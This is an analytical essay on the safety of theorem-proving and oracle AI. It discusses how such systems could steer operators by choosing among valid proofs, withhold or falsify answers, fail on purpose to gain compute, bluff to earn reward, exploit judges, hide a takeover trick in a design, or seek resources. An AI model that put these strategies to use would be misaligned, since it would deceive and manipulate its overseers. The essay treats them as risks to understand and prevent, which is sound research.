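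If one system answers all the questions and its objective counts the total, it loses one success by giving a false no, but later gains can outweigh that loss. In the earlier example, turning a later question from hard to easy adds 0.35 to the expected total. The false no is therefore worthwhile if the resulting proof would make three later questions easy, since 3 × 0.35 is 1.05. The same calculation applies to a system that refuses to answer a numerical question, because it also loses a success. Choosing between two finished proofs involves no such loss, since either one counts as a success.

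Christiano later withdrew the proposal, because even separate answerers that never communicate might coordinate their answers.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* suggests using interactive proofs to check the "no" answers. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers a series of questions from a much weaker verifier, which chooses some of them at random. A prover defending a false claim is very likely to give an inconsistent answer. Complexity theorists have shown that this method works for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Whether a given proof is the shortest is such a problem, because a computer can try every shorter string in turn, reusing the same small amount of memory.

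The operator could therefore verify a "no" answer in principle, but this may require too much computation from the prover. Standard protocols require it to calculate sums over all the candidates, about 10³⁰¹ for proofs of 1,000 bits, unless it can find a shortcut. The post does not establish how much computation the prover would need, and says that the amount could make the approach useless.

Even with interactive proofs, the system can refuse to take part, and the operator can't tell refusal from inability. The post describes this as a potentially fatal obstacle, because an AI could withhold answers to guide people toward particular questions. One suggestion in the post is to decide in advance which question will follow each possible response. According to the post, this might be a severe handicap when using an AI to avert a catastrophe, which is its aim. It would be less of a handicap for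 a mathematician with ten theorems to prove. If she commits to asking about all ten in a fixed order, neither a refusal nor a choice of proof can change which theorem she asks about next.

Another option is never to look at the proof. *Relevant limited AI* describes a system that sends its proofs to a verifier, which outputs 1 or 0 and then discards them. This removes the AI's choice between proofs, but the AI can still withhold one. Mathematicians would also lose much of what they want from a proof, such as progress on other problems. A commenter on Christiano's post observed that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also a major advance on a broader conjecture, which other mathematicians proved in full a few years later.

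An easier but less complete measure is to have an ordinary program standardize the proof before anybody reads it. The program could put independent lemmas in alphabetical order, rename the variables by a fixed rule and delete unused steps. This would remove the 22 bits of information that the order of ten lemmas can carry, without requiring anyone to find the shortest proof. But the program would not turn a geometric proof into an algebraic one, so the system could still choose between methods, and the influence of that choice on the reader is the easiest to predict.

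### Forecasts that make themselves true

A question about the future can also have several correct answers, because people's trust in a forecast can cause it to come true, as in the earlier example of the bank's depositors. Rubi and Johannes point out that a forecast of either rising or falling stock prices could prove accurate if the system gave it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work through a case in which a newspaper publishes an AI's estimate of the probability that a bank will suffer a run. If the published estimate is p, the actual probability becomes

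f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper published an estimate of 30%, the probability of a run would be 24.6%, so the estimate would be wrong. But the last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these estimates is exactly right once the newspaper publishes it. Oesterheld and colleagues call such estimates fixed points.

Scoring the system for accuracy does not ensure a harmless choice. The quadratic score is twice the probability forecast for the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. When forecasts can't influence events, a system gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. In the bank example, the honest estimates of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82. If the system picks between them, how it breaks the tie determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

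A system that maximizes this score would forecast a run with certainty, even though that forecast makes a run only likely, with a probability of 94.6%. The system scores 1 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.892, which is higher than for any of the three honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never an honest one.

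Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect training to produce honest forecasts anyway. When forecasts have no influence, a system gets the same score whether it reports its estimates or calculates which report will score best, and reporting its estimates takes less calculation. A system that had learned to just report its estimates would have no preference between the estimates of 10% and 90%, although it would still have to settle on one.

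A proof's effects on the world cannot make it a better answer to a mathematical question, so an objective confined to the current question removes the system's incentive to choose a proof for its effects. The same limit does not remove the forecaster's incentive, because a forecast can become more accurate by influencing the outcome it predicts.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual Oracle" to deal with self-fulfilling forecasts. After the system answers, a random event occasionally erases the answer before anybody sees it. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and rewards the system for its accuracy. If there is no erasure, the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

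R = I × S,

where S is the accuracy score and I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. An answer that people read earns nothing, so the system has no incentive to influence them. It does best to predict what will happen if nobody sees its prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network's error on erased predictions fell to zero during training, but its error on published ones did not, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody read the predictions.

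This loss of accuracy would not occur in mathematics, because a proof's validity does not depend on whether anyone reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second system the same question after an erasure, since the first system might factor this in and predict a world in which people read the second system's answer. That would not affect a proof's validity either.

Rubi and Johannes describe a related problem in which two companies each ask their own counterfactual oracle to forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the influence of its own forecast but accounts for people reading the other's, so self-fulfilling forecasts can return. This cannot happen when two provers work on the same theorem, because their answers do not affect whether it is true.

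But the design is also less necessary for mathematics. A forecaster's answer has to be erased because people could otherwise react to it before the outcome occurs. A kernel can check a proof as soon as it arrives, so the developer can finalize the reward and end the episode before she reads anything. This gives her the same protection without erasing any answers.

Both arrangements require an objective that ignores everything after the current episode. Suppose instead that a system's objective adds up rewards over many questions and that erasure occurs 1% of the time. An easier next question and success on the current one are then both worth a hundredth as much to the system, so it still does best by giving the answer whose effect on the operator helps it most. Extra compute also remains valuable to it, whether or not anybody reads the answer.

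Neither arrangement gives a system any reason to choose one valid proof over another. A system with a hidden preference about what its readers do next therefore loses no reward by picking the proof that serves that preference.

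## Mathematical questions that describe the world

A question can be purely mathematical and still describe something outside mathematics, as an engineer's equations describe a bridge. The person who wrote the question has aims in the world even if the system answering it does not, and a correct answer may serve those aims in a way she would not have chosen.

### From an expression to a plan

Hobson pointed out that his logical optimizer, which picks the most valuable of a set of expressions, is easy to convert into an AI that acts. Somebody has to supply a prior (here, a weight for each way the world might be), a rule for updating it on evidence, a set of possible actions and a utility function. Each action a then has its own expression, which gives the utility to expect from it:

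V(a) = Σ P(w | e) × U(w, a).

The sum runs over the possible worlds w. P(w | e) is the probability of w given the evidence e, and U(w, a) is the utility of taking action a in that world. Once somebody has written out the worlds, the evidence, and the functions P and U, V(a) depends only on mathematics, just as 2 × 6 − 3 does.

Suppose an operator needs a proof by Friday and asks the optimizer how to get one. She sets the utility at 1 if a proof appears in time and 0 otherwise. She lists two actions. Searching with her own 50 units of compute has a 0.39 chance of success, as in the earlier example. Borrowing idle machines on the network raises the chance to 0.59 if nobody is monitoring the network, but if somebody is, they will stop the search. Her prior probability of monitoring is one half, which gives borrowing an expected utility of only 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.30. However, her evidence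 includes the fact that an unapproved program ran undisturbed on the network for a month, which is nine times as likely if nobody is monitoring. This lowers the probability of monitoring to 0.1 and raises the expected utility of borrowing to 0.9 × 0.59, or about 0.53, so the optimizer returns the plan to borrow the machines.

The optimizer has no use for those machines. The plan is worth 0.53 whether or not the operator follows it, so the optimizer has no incentive to persuade her to follow it. The incentive to take the machines comes from the question, because she chose a utility function that counts only whether a proof appears by Friday.

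She can remove it by changing the question, for instance by subtracting 1 from the utility of any plan that uses machines without permission. But changing the question would not remove an incentive of the system itself. For example, a prover with the success objective has a reason to get more compute no matter which theorem she gives it.

She can see what she is asking for when there are only two actions, but not when the actions are all the plans that fit into a million characters. In that case, the optimizer will return the plan with the highest value, even if that value comes from something she forgot to forbid.

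Nobody could write out a full description of the real world by hand, but a developer could use a trained neural network to ask about it. The network is a fixed formula with its parameters as constants, so "the score that this network gives to plan a" is also a logical expression. The optimizer would return the plan with the highest score, which might be an excellent plan or one whose score is far too high.

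Some plans work by influencing the people who read them. If the model includes the operator and the possible actions are messages to her, the message with the highest value may be one that misleads her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a similar worry in a September 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo had suggested that a system that makes plans for hypothetical situations differs from an agent that pursues a goal in its own situation. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous. But he said that somebody could give it the actual world as its hypothetical situation without changing anything else, and that a plan that would harm the hypothetical operators might also harm the real ones.

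A program completes the conversion to an agent if it carries out each plan, adds the results to the evidence and queries the optimizer again. If the model then includes the machine that will choose the later plans, a plan that gives that machine more memory has a higher value now because it leads to better choices later. The optimizer would recommend getting itself more memory, although its objective still gives it no incentive to acquire any.

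### What an answer can influence

Questions differ in how much of the world they contain:

| Question | What it contains of the world | What an answer can influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does this theorem have a proof? | Nothing | What people believe about the theorem, and perhaps what they ask next |
| Which design is best according to this physical model? | Whatever the model covers | What people build, including features that the model leaves out |
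| Which theorems would be useful to prove? | People's aims and the state of their research | What researchers work on, and which ideas they adopt |
| Which program would make the best AI? | Whatever the test of a good AI covers | Everything that the new AI goes on to do |

Suppose a company asks for the battery design that stores the most energy for its weight, according to a model of the materials. The company will probably accept any design within 1% of the best, and there may be very many such designs. Some may catch fire when punctured. If the model doesn't cover punctures, the question doesn't exclude those designs, and a system with a preference about what people build could choose one of them.

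A developer could ask for useful theorems without mentioning the world by defining a theorem's usefulness as the number of steps it would save in the proofs of an existing library. This definition is a logical expression, and a system using it would find handy lemmas. But a researcher who wants to know what to prove about AI, or about a vaccine, has a use in mind that is not in the library. She must either describe that use in the question or judge the system's suggestions herself, in which case its success depends on her opinion.

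An answer that gives the design of another AI can have the largest effects, even if the question doesn't refer to the world. For example, Hobson's scoring rule for new optimizers is purely mathematical, but the program that scores highest might have its own goals.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* estimates what people could get from an AI that answers only formally stated questions. Its standard is a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe with AI. According to the post, such an AI could pretty clearly provide proofs, software that meets a specification, and ways to break codes. These would bring money and power but probably would not be pivotal. Designs for molecular machines would be pivotal, but it is unclear whether anyone could specify them mathematically. Better components for AI systems are probably possible, though not pivotal in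 themselves.

The post expresses less confidence in using the AI to find understandable programs that do the work of neural networks. A rule that leaves only one acceptable answer would prevent the AI from choosing a malicious program. But the post acknowledges that the program could still be unsafe for the same reasons as any other program selected by its score.

### The provability oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, argues that a question-answerer loses its usefulness as people make it safe. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive most of mathematics.

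Alice proposes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that this is safe only if its makers succeed in giving it that goal, and that an AI able to act in the world might protect people from other, more dangerous AIs. Giving up that ability would not be worthwhile if the oracle were only 0.01% safer. If people would just ask the oracle to write the code for an AI that acts, building the oracle safely is no easier than building that AI safely.

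Alice puts the machine in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that the radio waves depend on currents in the machine's transistors. She adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about its hardware. He says it can still manipulate the people who read its answers. Even if nobody tells it about humans, he adds, it may deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits, delivered at a fixed time.

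Bob then asks what anyone could do with a few bits. Alice says she would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob answers that an AI with the wrong goals could use each reply to steer the future towards another hostile AI that it might coordinate with.

So Alice narrows her proposal to proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. The proofs go to a verifier, which outputs a 0 or a 1 before thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but says the system is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. Knowing how the primes are distributed would not restrain anybody building a dangerous AI.

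Alice replies that the box could advance mathematics by two hundred years. Bob says that researchers at MIRI, which studies the theory of safe AI, rarely know exactly which theorem they want. Most of their work is thinking up theorems, so the box would put them perhaps a week or a month ahead. Alice then suggests letting it propose theorems, such as the outline of an agent that can safely build its own successors. Bob objects that this gives the AI a rich output channel and many ways to influence the design of future AI. It might hide a trick in the outline that later lets it take over, even if everything it proves about the outline is true.

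This objection assumes that the AI has aims in the world and knows something about it. A request for an AI design would provide some of that knowledge, even to a prover that had learned only mathematics.

Bob's estimate of a week or a month concerns one small field. A comment on the page suggests a broader use, since the box is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that decides whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a formula. Engineers use such programs to check chip designs, for example, and they usually do know what they want to check.

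### Could a proof make the world safer?

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo, in which he said that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, this "would immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research". He added that he would not know how to build even that AI without killing everybody.

Yudkowsky imagined aliens who will hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of three numbers, two of which add up to the third. People might then build a "shallow" prover that had memorized huge numbers of proof patterns by practising on its own and combined them with a very deep search. It would not need to understand mathematics as abstractly as humans do. He was not sure this would work, but he thought a superhuman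 prover of formal theorems that was not an agent was plausibly much easier to build than a safe AI for more useful work. He noted, however, that people prove theorems with abilities they also use to make tools and manipulate one another, so a prover's abilities might generalize in the same way.

The obstacle is finding a theorem that would do for humanity what the ABC conjecture does in the story. In March 2022 Yudkowsky, Ngo, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah took questions from readers, in a session that MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced. One reader hoped that a prover could find an optimizer and prove that it would never create other optimizers that defeat its purpose.

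One respondent considered the theorem that a program, given a correct description of what each action leads to, selects the best action. Such a program is easy to define, because it can compare every action and take the best, as in Hobson's conversion. Writing the description is most of the work. Nobody knows the complete laws of physics, and a usable description would have to be much less detailed than those laws anyway. Someone would still have to calculate what each action leads to and evaluate the result. The respondent argued that by the time people could write all this down, they could probably build a safe AI directly.

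Another reply asked how one would state the theorem that an AI will put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. It said that anyone who could state this theorem would already have done 250% of the work of aligning an AI. The reader answered that his theorem was meant only to give people an AI that reliably produced the strawberries, probably while destroying the world. He thought this would still be progress towards an AI that does what its makers specify. His idea divides the problem sensibly, but getting an AI to do what is specified would not by itself make anyone safer, because the AI could still destroy the world in doing it.

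Some safety properties are much easier to state. A developer can specify that a program never reads another program's memory, and have an AI write the code and prove that it complies. *Provably Safe AI*, a forum post, argues that AI theorem proving could rapidly replace today's insecure software with provably correct code, leaving attackers far fewer vulnerabilities to exploit. In a talk with the same title, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems succeeded at writing verified code 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

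*Provably safe systems* (2023) argues, more ambitiously, that people can trust machine-checked proofs of safety whether or not the AI that produced them is aligned. This is right about the proofs, because a hostile prover cannot prove a false theorem if the kernel is sound. But the program that comes with a proof may do anything the specification does not forbid, so the AI's aims still matter wherever the specification is incomplete. Bob's objection to theorem provers is therefore too strong for software security, where people can often say in advance what they want to prove. It is stronger for the safety of a general AI, because nobody yet knows how to write that specification.

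*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* instead proposes using the prover to make more than $100 billion, for instance in finance or materials science, and spending the money on an intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AI research. This plan does not require any single theorem to save the world. By the post's figures, the CIA costs about $15 billion a year and the NSA about $10 billion, so one very rich person could pay for something similar. The prover would help the agency by breaking codes and finding unknown flaws in software. An international organization would then persuade countries to ban the research and help enforce the ban. The post describes this last part as the least worked out.

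A commenter objected that these are two plans, one for making a lot of money and another for saving the world with it. The commenter argued that plenty of capable people are already trying to make money with AI, and that persuading a billionaire or a government to pay might be easier. The respondent agreed and added that a rich backer would let the work start immediately, without waiting for the prover, but maintained that a prover might bring advantages besides money.

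The objection is good because the difficult part is getting governments to agree, and a theorem would not do that. Another commenter warned that people would try to steal a machine that was making $100 billion. The answer was to keep it shielded and off the internet so that probably only a state could steal it, but states are the most likely to want a machine that breaks codes.

### Correct answers that are dangerous

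Richard Kennaway, replying to a forum question about the dangers of a theorem-proving AI, imagined people asking it about the great unsolved problems of physics, such as how to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity. Its answers make it easy to build weapons that turn matter directly into energy or make radioactive material decay all at once, and everyone dies soon afterwards. Kennaway concluded that some answers are dangerous to know. The AI in his story does what people ask and may want nothing at all.

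His weapons are speculative, and a physical theory does not usually come with building instructions. Encryption is a more ordinary example that needs no physics. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on numbers that are the product of two large primes, and anyone who can find the primes can break it. The question "What are the prime factors of this number?" does not refer to the world and has exactly one correct answer, apart from the order of the factors. The system therefore has no choice between correct answers to exploit, but its answer can still let someone read a bank's encrypted communications.

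A short horizon and a canonical answer don't help here, because they protect people only from the system's choices. One-bit answers may not help either, since a series of them can encode a weapon design, just as it can encode a proof.

The remaining protection is to control who asks questions and who sees the answers. An operator can refuse a question about weapons, but she may not recognize every dangerous question in advance. A fast way to factor large numbers could appear as a lemma in the answer to an innocent question about primes.

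## Which objective training produces

Developers of a modern mathematical AI write a rule for scoring answers, and training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its answers score well. They don't write the expression objective or the success objective into the network. The finished network's objective, if it has one, is much harder to find out than the scoring rule, which anyone with the code can read.

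### Training by checked answers

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. In this method, a model proposes answers to a question, a checker scores them, and an algorithm changes the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In theorem proving, the reward is typically a binary signal of whether a completed proof succeeded, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

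Hubert and colleagues trained the network of AlphaProof, a well-documented formal prover, in three stages. They first trained it to predict text, using about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of public code and mathematical writing. They then trained it to imitate people, using about 300,000 examples from Mathlib that pair an unfinished proof with the next step, or tactic, the proof's author used.

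The last stage was reinforcement learning, which needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. It translated only 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems correctly on the first attempt, but AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove even a mistranslated statement.

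For each attempt, a program called the matchmaker picks a statement, decides at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it, and sets a limit on the search. The network receives the current state of the proof and suggests tactics, Lean applies them, and the search continues from the results. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the problem into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. Parts that take three and seven steps give −7, while two parts of five steps each give −5, so the rule favours even splits.

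The search decides where to look next partly by estimating V, the total reward still to come, which is minus the number of steps left. It gives a tactic the value

Q = γ^(−V − 1),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic with V at −5 would be worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and one with V at −10 would be worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

When the search finds a proof, the network trains on it, learning to suggest the tactics that worked and to predict how many steps remained. The developers filter out failed attempts, so the network learns nothing from them.

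DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a general language model that reasons in words. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with a model already trained on text in several languages and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked solutions. They prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and rewarded it based only on whether the final answer was correct and the format was right.

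The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes four, and the correct one earns 1 while the others earn 0. The algorithm subtracts the average (0.25) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.43), which gives 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. It then makes the words of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

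This training produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer because the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. The developers did not reward length. Presumably, longer reasoning more often led to a correct answer, so training reinforced it.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the developers had the model imitate a few thousand conversational examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Next, they had it imitate more examples, covering both reasoning and other tasks, before a final round of reinforcement learning that also aimed at helpful and harmless replies. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar mixture for an open model, which learned from examples, preferences between answers, and checkable rewards in mathematics, coding and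 other areas.

R1's network influences how much compute it uses, because writing more takes more compute and it writes more on harder questions. In AlphaProof, the matchmaker sets the search limit, so the network does not influence its own compute use.

AlphaProof's matchmaker allows a longer search after recent failures on the same statement. A system that sought compute and planned far enough ahead could therefore gain by failing on purpose. But training does not encourage this, because the network learns only from successful attempts.

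### Rewarded behaviour and learned aims

A reward records that something happened, and it may record something slightly different from what the developer hoped for. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the values from one reproduction of R1's training. An answer that fully matches the correct one earns 2, one that does not match earns −1.5, and a missing or unreadable answer earns −2. (A separate reward of 1 or −1 depends on the format.) If a guess is right with probability p, its expected reward is

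2p − 1.5(1 − p) = 3.5p − 1.5.

This is more than −2 even when p is zero, so the model always does better by guessing than by leaving out the answer.

Rewards like these may have visible effects. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that a model that missed flaws while writing a solution could recognize them when it checked the solution separately. They suggest that training may have encouraged the model to guess or bluff. Their other explanation is that a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong solution look well supported, which would require no incentive to bluff.

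A developer can try to make the reward harder to exploit. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek's developers avoided using a neural network to judge R1-Zero's answers because they found that the model might exploit such a judge during large-scale training. Fixed rules for comparing answers are harder to exploit.

Even a perfect reward for valid answers would not guarantee a system whose objective is to give them. The training code uses the reward to adjust the network, as a greyhound breeder uses race times to choose which dogs to breed. Breeding for speed can produce dogs that love to chase a lure, but it does not make them care about their recorded times.

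*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a search for a policy, or way of choosing actions, that earns a high reward. It names two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the reward favours the wrong behaviour, such as guessing. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns an aim that fits the reward during training but not in new situations.

Training a mathematical AI could produce a search habit with no aim beyond the problem. The network would learn which tactics tend to help with which kinds of goals, and suggest them. It might be extremely good at this and still have no preference about whether anyone runs it tomorrow. If the search compares possible proofs only by length, the whole system is close to having the expression objective.

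Training could also produce a success objective. The system would then represent that a checker will score its answer, and choose whatever it expects to pass. On an ordinary theorem, it would look for a proof, like the system with the search habit. But if somebody gave it a way to rent another machine, it would also have a reason to consider renting one.

The system could instead have learned some other preference that happened to score well in training. It might favour detailed explanations because these usually accompanied correct answers, or favour whatever makes a reader approve. Such a preference might be harmless, but it might also give the system reasons other than proving more theorems to influence people.

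Suppose three systems, one of each kind, give identical answers to every training question. They earn identical rewards, so the developer can't tell from the rewards which system it has. It would have to look inside the network or test it in situations where the three would act differently.

Training still makes some results more likely than others. AlphaProof's network learns to imitate successful tactics on one theorem at a time and has never had a chance to improve its results by acquiring hardware. A learned habit of searching for proofs is enough to explain its performance. More compute would help it if it wanted success, but that does not show that it wants anything. On past Olympiad problems, its success rate rose from 33.2% with two minutes on one of Google's AI chips to 58.3% with an average of 500 chip-days per problem.

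A success objective is more plausible in a general model trained on many kinds of checked tasks. Proofs, programs and numerical answers require different methods, but "find out what the checker accepts and produce it" works for all of them. A model that can reason about checkers might learn this strategy instead of a separate habit for each task, or alongside those habits. This does not establish that training favours the general strategy over a collection of habits.

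AlphaProof's training also depends slightly on the physical machine. When two tactics lead to the same state, the search prefers the tactic with the lower combination of text length and execution time. It also sets a time limit for each tactic, in addition to Lean's own limit on computational steps. Both rules make training depend on elapsed time, as a limit in seconds would for Hobson's optimizer, but the effect is probably negligible for ordinary proof steps.

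### From preferences about theorems to preferences about the world

Charlie Steiner, answering the same forum question as Richard Kennaway, thought the danger depended on how the theorem prover came about. If it simply came into existence and met its specification, it would be much less dangerous than an optimizer that people had trained without understanding it. Training might produce an agent whose preferences about solving theorems generalize to preferences about the real world.

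Steiner warned that an AI trained on theorems could have preferences about much more than which theorems people asked it to prove, because nobody would have chosen how its preferences generalized. He also expected such an AI to find creative ways to exploit its hardware, software and users if information about the world leaked to it.

A preference that is useful in training could become a preference about people. As a hypothetical example, suppose a prover comes to prefer states with fewer open goals, which in Lean are statements not yet proved. In Lean, this preference makes it finish proofs. A broader system might apply the same preference to its users' unanswered questions, and therefore try to stop people from asking any.

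The reply in the forum discussion was that developers do not need to train a prover on anything except mathematics, which would presumably reduce the risk. If a system has no representation of users, its preference about open goals cannot become a preference about users, though later training on broader data could still extend it to them.

Real provers are also exposed to more information about the world than the reply assumes. The public code and mathematical writing used to train AlphaProof very likely contain information about memory, processors, programmers and mathematicians. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a much smaller prover from scratch. Its network was trained on 10 billion tokens of text related to mathematics and code, then on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, before practising on 96,967 Lean statements. It solved 50.8% of the problems in a standard test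 set, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute.

Even this prover was first trained on human writing. Kripner and Straka consider training on examples necessary before reinforcement learning, because it is hard to produce tactics that are both valid and varied. A developer might be able to use formal proofs alone, which would give her a stronger reason to expect the prover to be ignorant of the world, but it might also be a worse prover.

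### An oracle with no concept of itself

An AI could know a great deal about computers without knowing that it runs on one. In 2019 Steven Byrnes proposed building such a system in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a forum post that he labelled preliminary brainstorming. The oracle would build a model of the world by learning to predict missing parts of data from the internet. That model would not treat the oracle, its actions or their consequences as special.

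If the oracle ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might know from the news that the supercomputer hosted an AI project, but it would not conclude that it was that AI. To get a cure for cancer, people would have it calculate the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers a cure within ten years, and then try the treatment described in that scenario.

Repeated use would complicate this. If the oracle had already helped cure cancer, the most likely route to a cure for Alzheimer's disease might be another answer from the same oracle. The oracle would then have to predict its own answer as it would predict anyone else's. Byrnes suggested avoiding this by asking the oracle for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle.

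He claimed that manipulation, self-preservation, acquiring resources and the other drives that the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had predicted were "completely out of the question" for such a system. If the system does not know that its calculation happens in the physical world, it can't plan to run it on a bigger computer.

One critic agreed that an oracle of this kind would probably be safe from such behaviour, but saw no way to build one. A system that affects the world can often predict the world better if it knows about its own effects. Training for accurate prediction could therefore produce self-knowledge, and the critic did not see how anyone could tell in advance whether it had. Byrnes conceded that one of his main examples was wrong. He had assumed that if an ideal computer found the best program for predicting the internet, that program would be self-unaware. But the program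 might have a concept of itself even if the search process does not.

Another commenter suggested keeping information about the system out of its data, but expected this to be very difficult. He had worked for a company that removed enough personal details from advertising data to meet the legal standard, yet could still narrow a record down to about three people. Byrnes preferred to leave the data alone and prevent the system from recording facts about its own operation, which he considered a problem of hardware and software design. That may keep out direct records, but the system could still infer what it is.

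A related objection is that a capable oracle needs some self-knowledge. To learn well, it has to notice what it does not know. This seems close to noticing that it could answer faster with more compute, and it is unclear how to train an AI to do only one of these. AlphaProof offers a partial answer. Its network estimates how many steps remain in a proof, while a separate program decides how much search to allow, so the network can learn to judge difficulty without learning anything about its hardware.

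The commenter who had worked with advertising data also argued that resource-seeking does not require self-knowledge. Evolution has no concept of itself, yet it has produced organisms that gather resources and reproduce. Byrnes replied by distinguishing trial and error from foresight. Bacteria do not plan to survive an antibiotic, but those that happen to resist it leave more descendants. A person can foresee a benefit and act to get it on the first try. Byrnes accepted that programs might find useful effects in the physical world by trial and error, but thought only foresight was unusually dangerous.

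The commenter responded with a story about a program whose only goal is to fill memory with zeros. By accident it finds a security flaw that gives it access to more memory. It then discovers that flooding other computers with requests brings back more zeros, and eventually it destroys life on Earth with radiation. He admitted that the story required a lot of luck, and it seems to require far too much, because most accidental steps would crash the program or prompt somebody to stop it, and nothing guides it from one success to the next.

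Evolution had an enormous number of organisms and a way to preserve what worked. Training has some of the same advantages because it runs a model through millions of attempts and reinforces the successful ones. The objection is therefore stronger against training than against a finished oracle, as with the chess program that learned to take memory from other programs.

Byrnes's proposal would not fit today's mathematical systems, because he thought it incompatible with reinforcement learning. His main example of a self-aware system was a reinforcement learning agent, because it represents its own actions. AlphaProof may have little or no concept of itself, but its developers would have to establish that from its design, since reinforcement learning does not ensure it.

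### Narrow provers and general models with tools

General models lack most of the protection that ignorance gives a narrow prover. They can describe how a language model works, although they may not always apply this knowledge to themselves.

Tools give a model the means to act. R1 could not use search engines or calculators, but Guo and colleagues did not think it would be hard to train a later version to use them. Feng and colleagues built Aletheia, a mathematical research agent, on a version of Google's Gemini model that they had trained extensively to use tools. One part of Aletheia generates a solution, another checks it, and a third revises it. They found that internet access alone did not prevent invented citations, but training the model to search and browse the web greatly reduced them.

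| | AlphaProof | DeepSeek-R1 | Aletheia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sources of knowledge | Code, mathematical text and Lean proofs | Broad text, worked examples and checked answers | Broad text and training in tool use |
| Available actions | Lean tactics | Written text | Written text, web searches, browsing and Python programs |
| What determines its use of compute | A separate program sets the search limit | The model's own answer length, within its limits | The length of its attempts, up to a fixed number |

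Training a model to use tools can reinforce actions such as web searches in the same way that it reinforces useful steps of reasoning. If reading a web page leads to a correct answer, the reward can make similar searches more likely. A mathematician would want the system to search the literature, but a reward based only on the final answer does not distinguish a permitted action from a forbidden one that works equally well. Developers have to make that distinction by limiting the tools or by scoring how the model uses them.

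Formal provers and general agents are also becoming harder to tell apart. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, a Lean prover trained to call tools, solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. Such a prover may still submit every proof to Lean's kernel, but it is no longer trained only to choose the next tactic.

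Developers can also keep the general model separate from the prover. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Hubert and colleagues had Gemini propose hundreds of possible answers to problems that required one. AlphaProof, which worked only on formal statements, quickly refuted most of the wrong answers, then proved what it could of the rest. This arrangement lets developers give the prover a large amount of compute without giving it a web browser. The general model may still have aims of its own, so developers also have to limit what it can do with the prover's results.

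## How systems that do mathematics have behaved

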